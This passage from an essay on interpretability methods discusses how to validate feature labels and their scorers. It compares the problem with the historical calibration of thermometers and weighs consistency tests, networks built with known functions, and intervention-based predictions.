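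Chang's history also includes a test that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Granados Mateo recounts in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault checked whether thermometers of the same kind agreed when he varied their construction. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass differed by more than 5°C at high temperatures. Air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3°C of each other. This was a good reason to prefer air thermometers, though it did not prove that they were right.

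Current scorers do badly on a consistency test of this sort. When researchers changed only the random draw of examples, individual features' scores under one draw were weakly related to their scores under another. Until this improves, a single feature's score is an unreliable measure of its label's quality. Passing the test would not show that a scorer is accurate, since a scorer that gives every label full marks is perfectly consistent.

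Where no single standard is clearly right, scientists have looked for several that agree. Barwich and Chang describe how the porcelain maker Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank. Scientists eventually dropped his method because several others agreed reasonably well with each other but not with his. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* notes that inaccurate measurements can also converge because of a common bias. Agreement is more convincing when the instruments work in different ways. For example, the physicist Claude Pouillet used an air thermometer, a thermocouple and alcohol thermometers to find the freezing point of mercury, and their readings converged at around −40°C.

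Several language models that grade the same label are not independent in this way. In the intruder test, Claude's accuracy across features correlated at 0.91 with that of QwQ 32b, another language model, and at 0.84 with people's. The gap is weak evidence that the models resemble each other, because people did only 10 to 20 rounds per feature while the models did 100, and the extra noise in the human scores would lower their correlation with Claude's. Still, people learned to read and reason differently from language models, so we expect some of their mistakes to differ. This is a good reason to keep people involved even if scorers become more accurate on average, but it holds only if the people don't rely on the same incomplete examples as the scorer.

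This suggests that human verdicts are better treated as initial evidence about a label than as the final authority. When people and a scorer disagree, either may be wrong, so the disagreement is a reason to test the label on new texts. Treating the human verdict as final would make the scorer wrong by definition.

The comparison with temperature has limits. Thermodynamics eventually explained why gas thermometers were better, but interpretability has no comparably strong theory of what a feature is or which features a model should have. Barwich and Chang also quote the philosopher Eran Tal, who doubts that the iterative process that worked for physical quantities can validate questionnaires about well-being. They disagree with him about sensory measurements, but his doubt seems relevant to labels, which also depend on what people mean by words. The requirement of "sufficient agreement" with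 the earlier standard is also vague enough that researchers could dismiss any human verdict they found inconvenient. They can reduce this risk by deciding, before seeing the ratings, what evidence would overrule a rater.

### Networks with known functions

Researchers can get an answer key by building a network in which they already know what each part does, for instance by translating a short program into the network's weights. Suppose one unit fires exactly when a name appears for the second time in a text. An explainer writes a label from some examples, and scorers and raters then judge it. If the label is "names", the researchers know from the program that it is too broad, even if the raters accept it. With enough such units, researchers could measure how often explainers, scorers and raters are each wrong.

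Someone still has to compare the label with the program. The label "repeated names" is plausible but too broad, because it also covers the third and fourth time a name appears, when the unit does not fire. But this comparison is much easier than the original task because the program defines exactly when the unit should fire.

It is less clear whether the error rates carry over to ordinary models, which is Collins's objection to calibration again. A unit built on purpose has a description from the start, but a trained model may store many overlapping concepts in the same numbers, and some of its features may have no short description at all. An SAE trained on the built network could also split one known function among several features, as happens in feature absorption, and the program would not specify a label for each.

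Oikarinen and Weng checked their labels on the final layer of an image classifier, where the neurons' functions are already known. But those neurons were trained to match categories that people had already named. Features in the middle of a network were not, so they are probably harder to label. A rater or scorer that fails on known functions is therefore unlikely to do better on real features, but one that succeeds may still fail on them.

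### Predicting the effect of an intervention

Researchers can intervene on the model they want to understand, so they don't need results from an artificial network to carry over to it. Paulo and Belrose criticise scores based on predicting activations as "entirely correlational", because such scores may miss a feature's effect on the model's output. The alternative is to use the label to predict that effect, then change the feature's activation and check the prediction.

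A rater has to make her prediction before seeing the output, because almost any change can seem to fit a label afterwards. Suppose she reads only the label and picks which of ten words will become more likely when researchers strengthen the feature. If she is right in eight out of ten independent trials, guessing is a very poor explanation, because it would produce a score that high in fewer than one in a million sets of ten trials. Repeating the trials with another feature's label would show whether she used the label.

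The reviewer's prediction is checked against the recorded change in the output, so the result does not depend on her confidence or on how plausible the label looked. An intervention can also reveal a faulty label that raters would approve. For example, nobody who read the label "references to coffee" would predict that suppressing the feature makes a model write "casket" instead of "coffin".

A successful prediction still leaves several things unproved. "Drinks" might predict the effects of a coffee feature as well as "coffee" does, unless the ten words include other drinks. Researchers may also strengthen a feature far beyond its normal range and produce behaviour that it never causes in ordinary use. A feature can also have the predicted effect in the texts researchers tried but not in others.

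A failed test is also ambiguous. When researchers switch a feature off, other parts of the network may compensate, so the output may hardly change even though the feature normally contributes to it. The label may also accurately describe the feature's inputs but not its effect on the output.

A more demanding intervention tests many labels at once. While the model is running, researchers replace its features' real activations with ones that a person or language model has predicted from the labels. If the predictions are good enough, the model should work almost as well as before. Paulo and Belrose report that they tried this in earlier work, with mostly negative results. Raters' approval of the labels couldn't outweigh those results, but the results don't identify the bad labels, or even show that bad labels caused the failure. The predictor may have applied good labels badly, and small errors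 in many features may have added up to a large one in the output.
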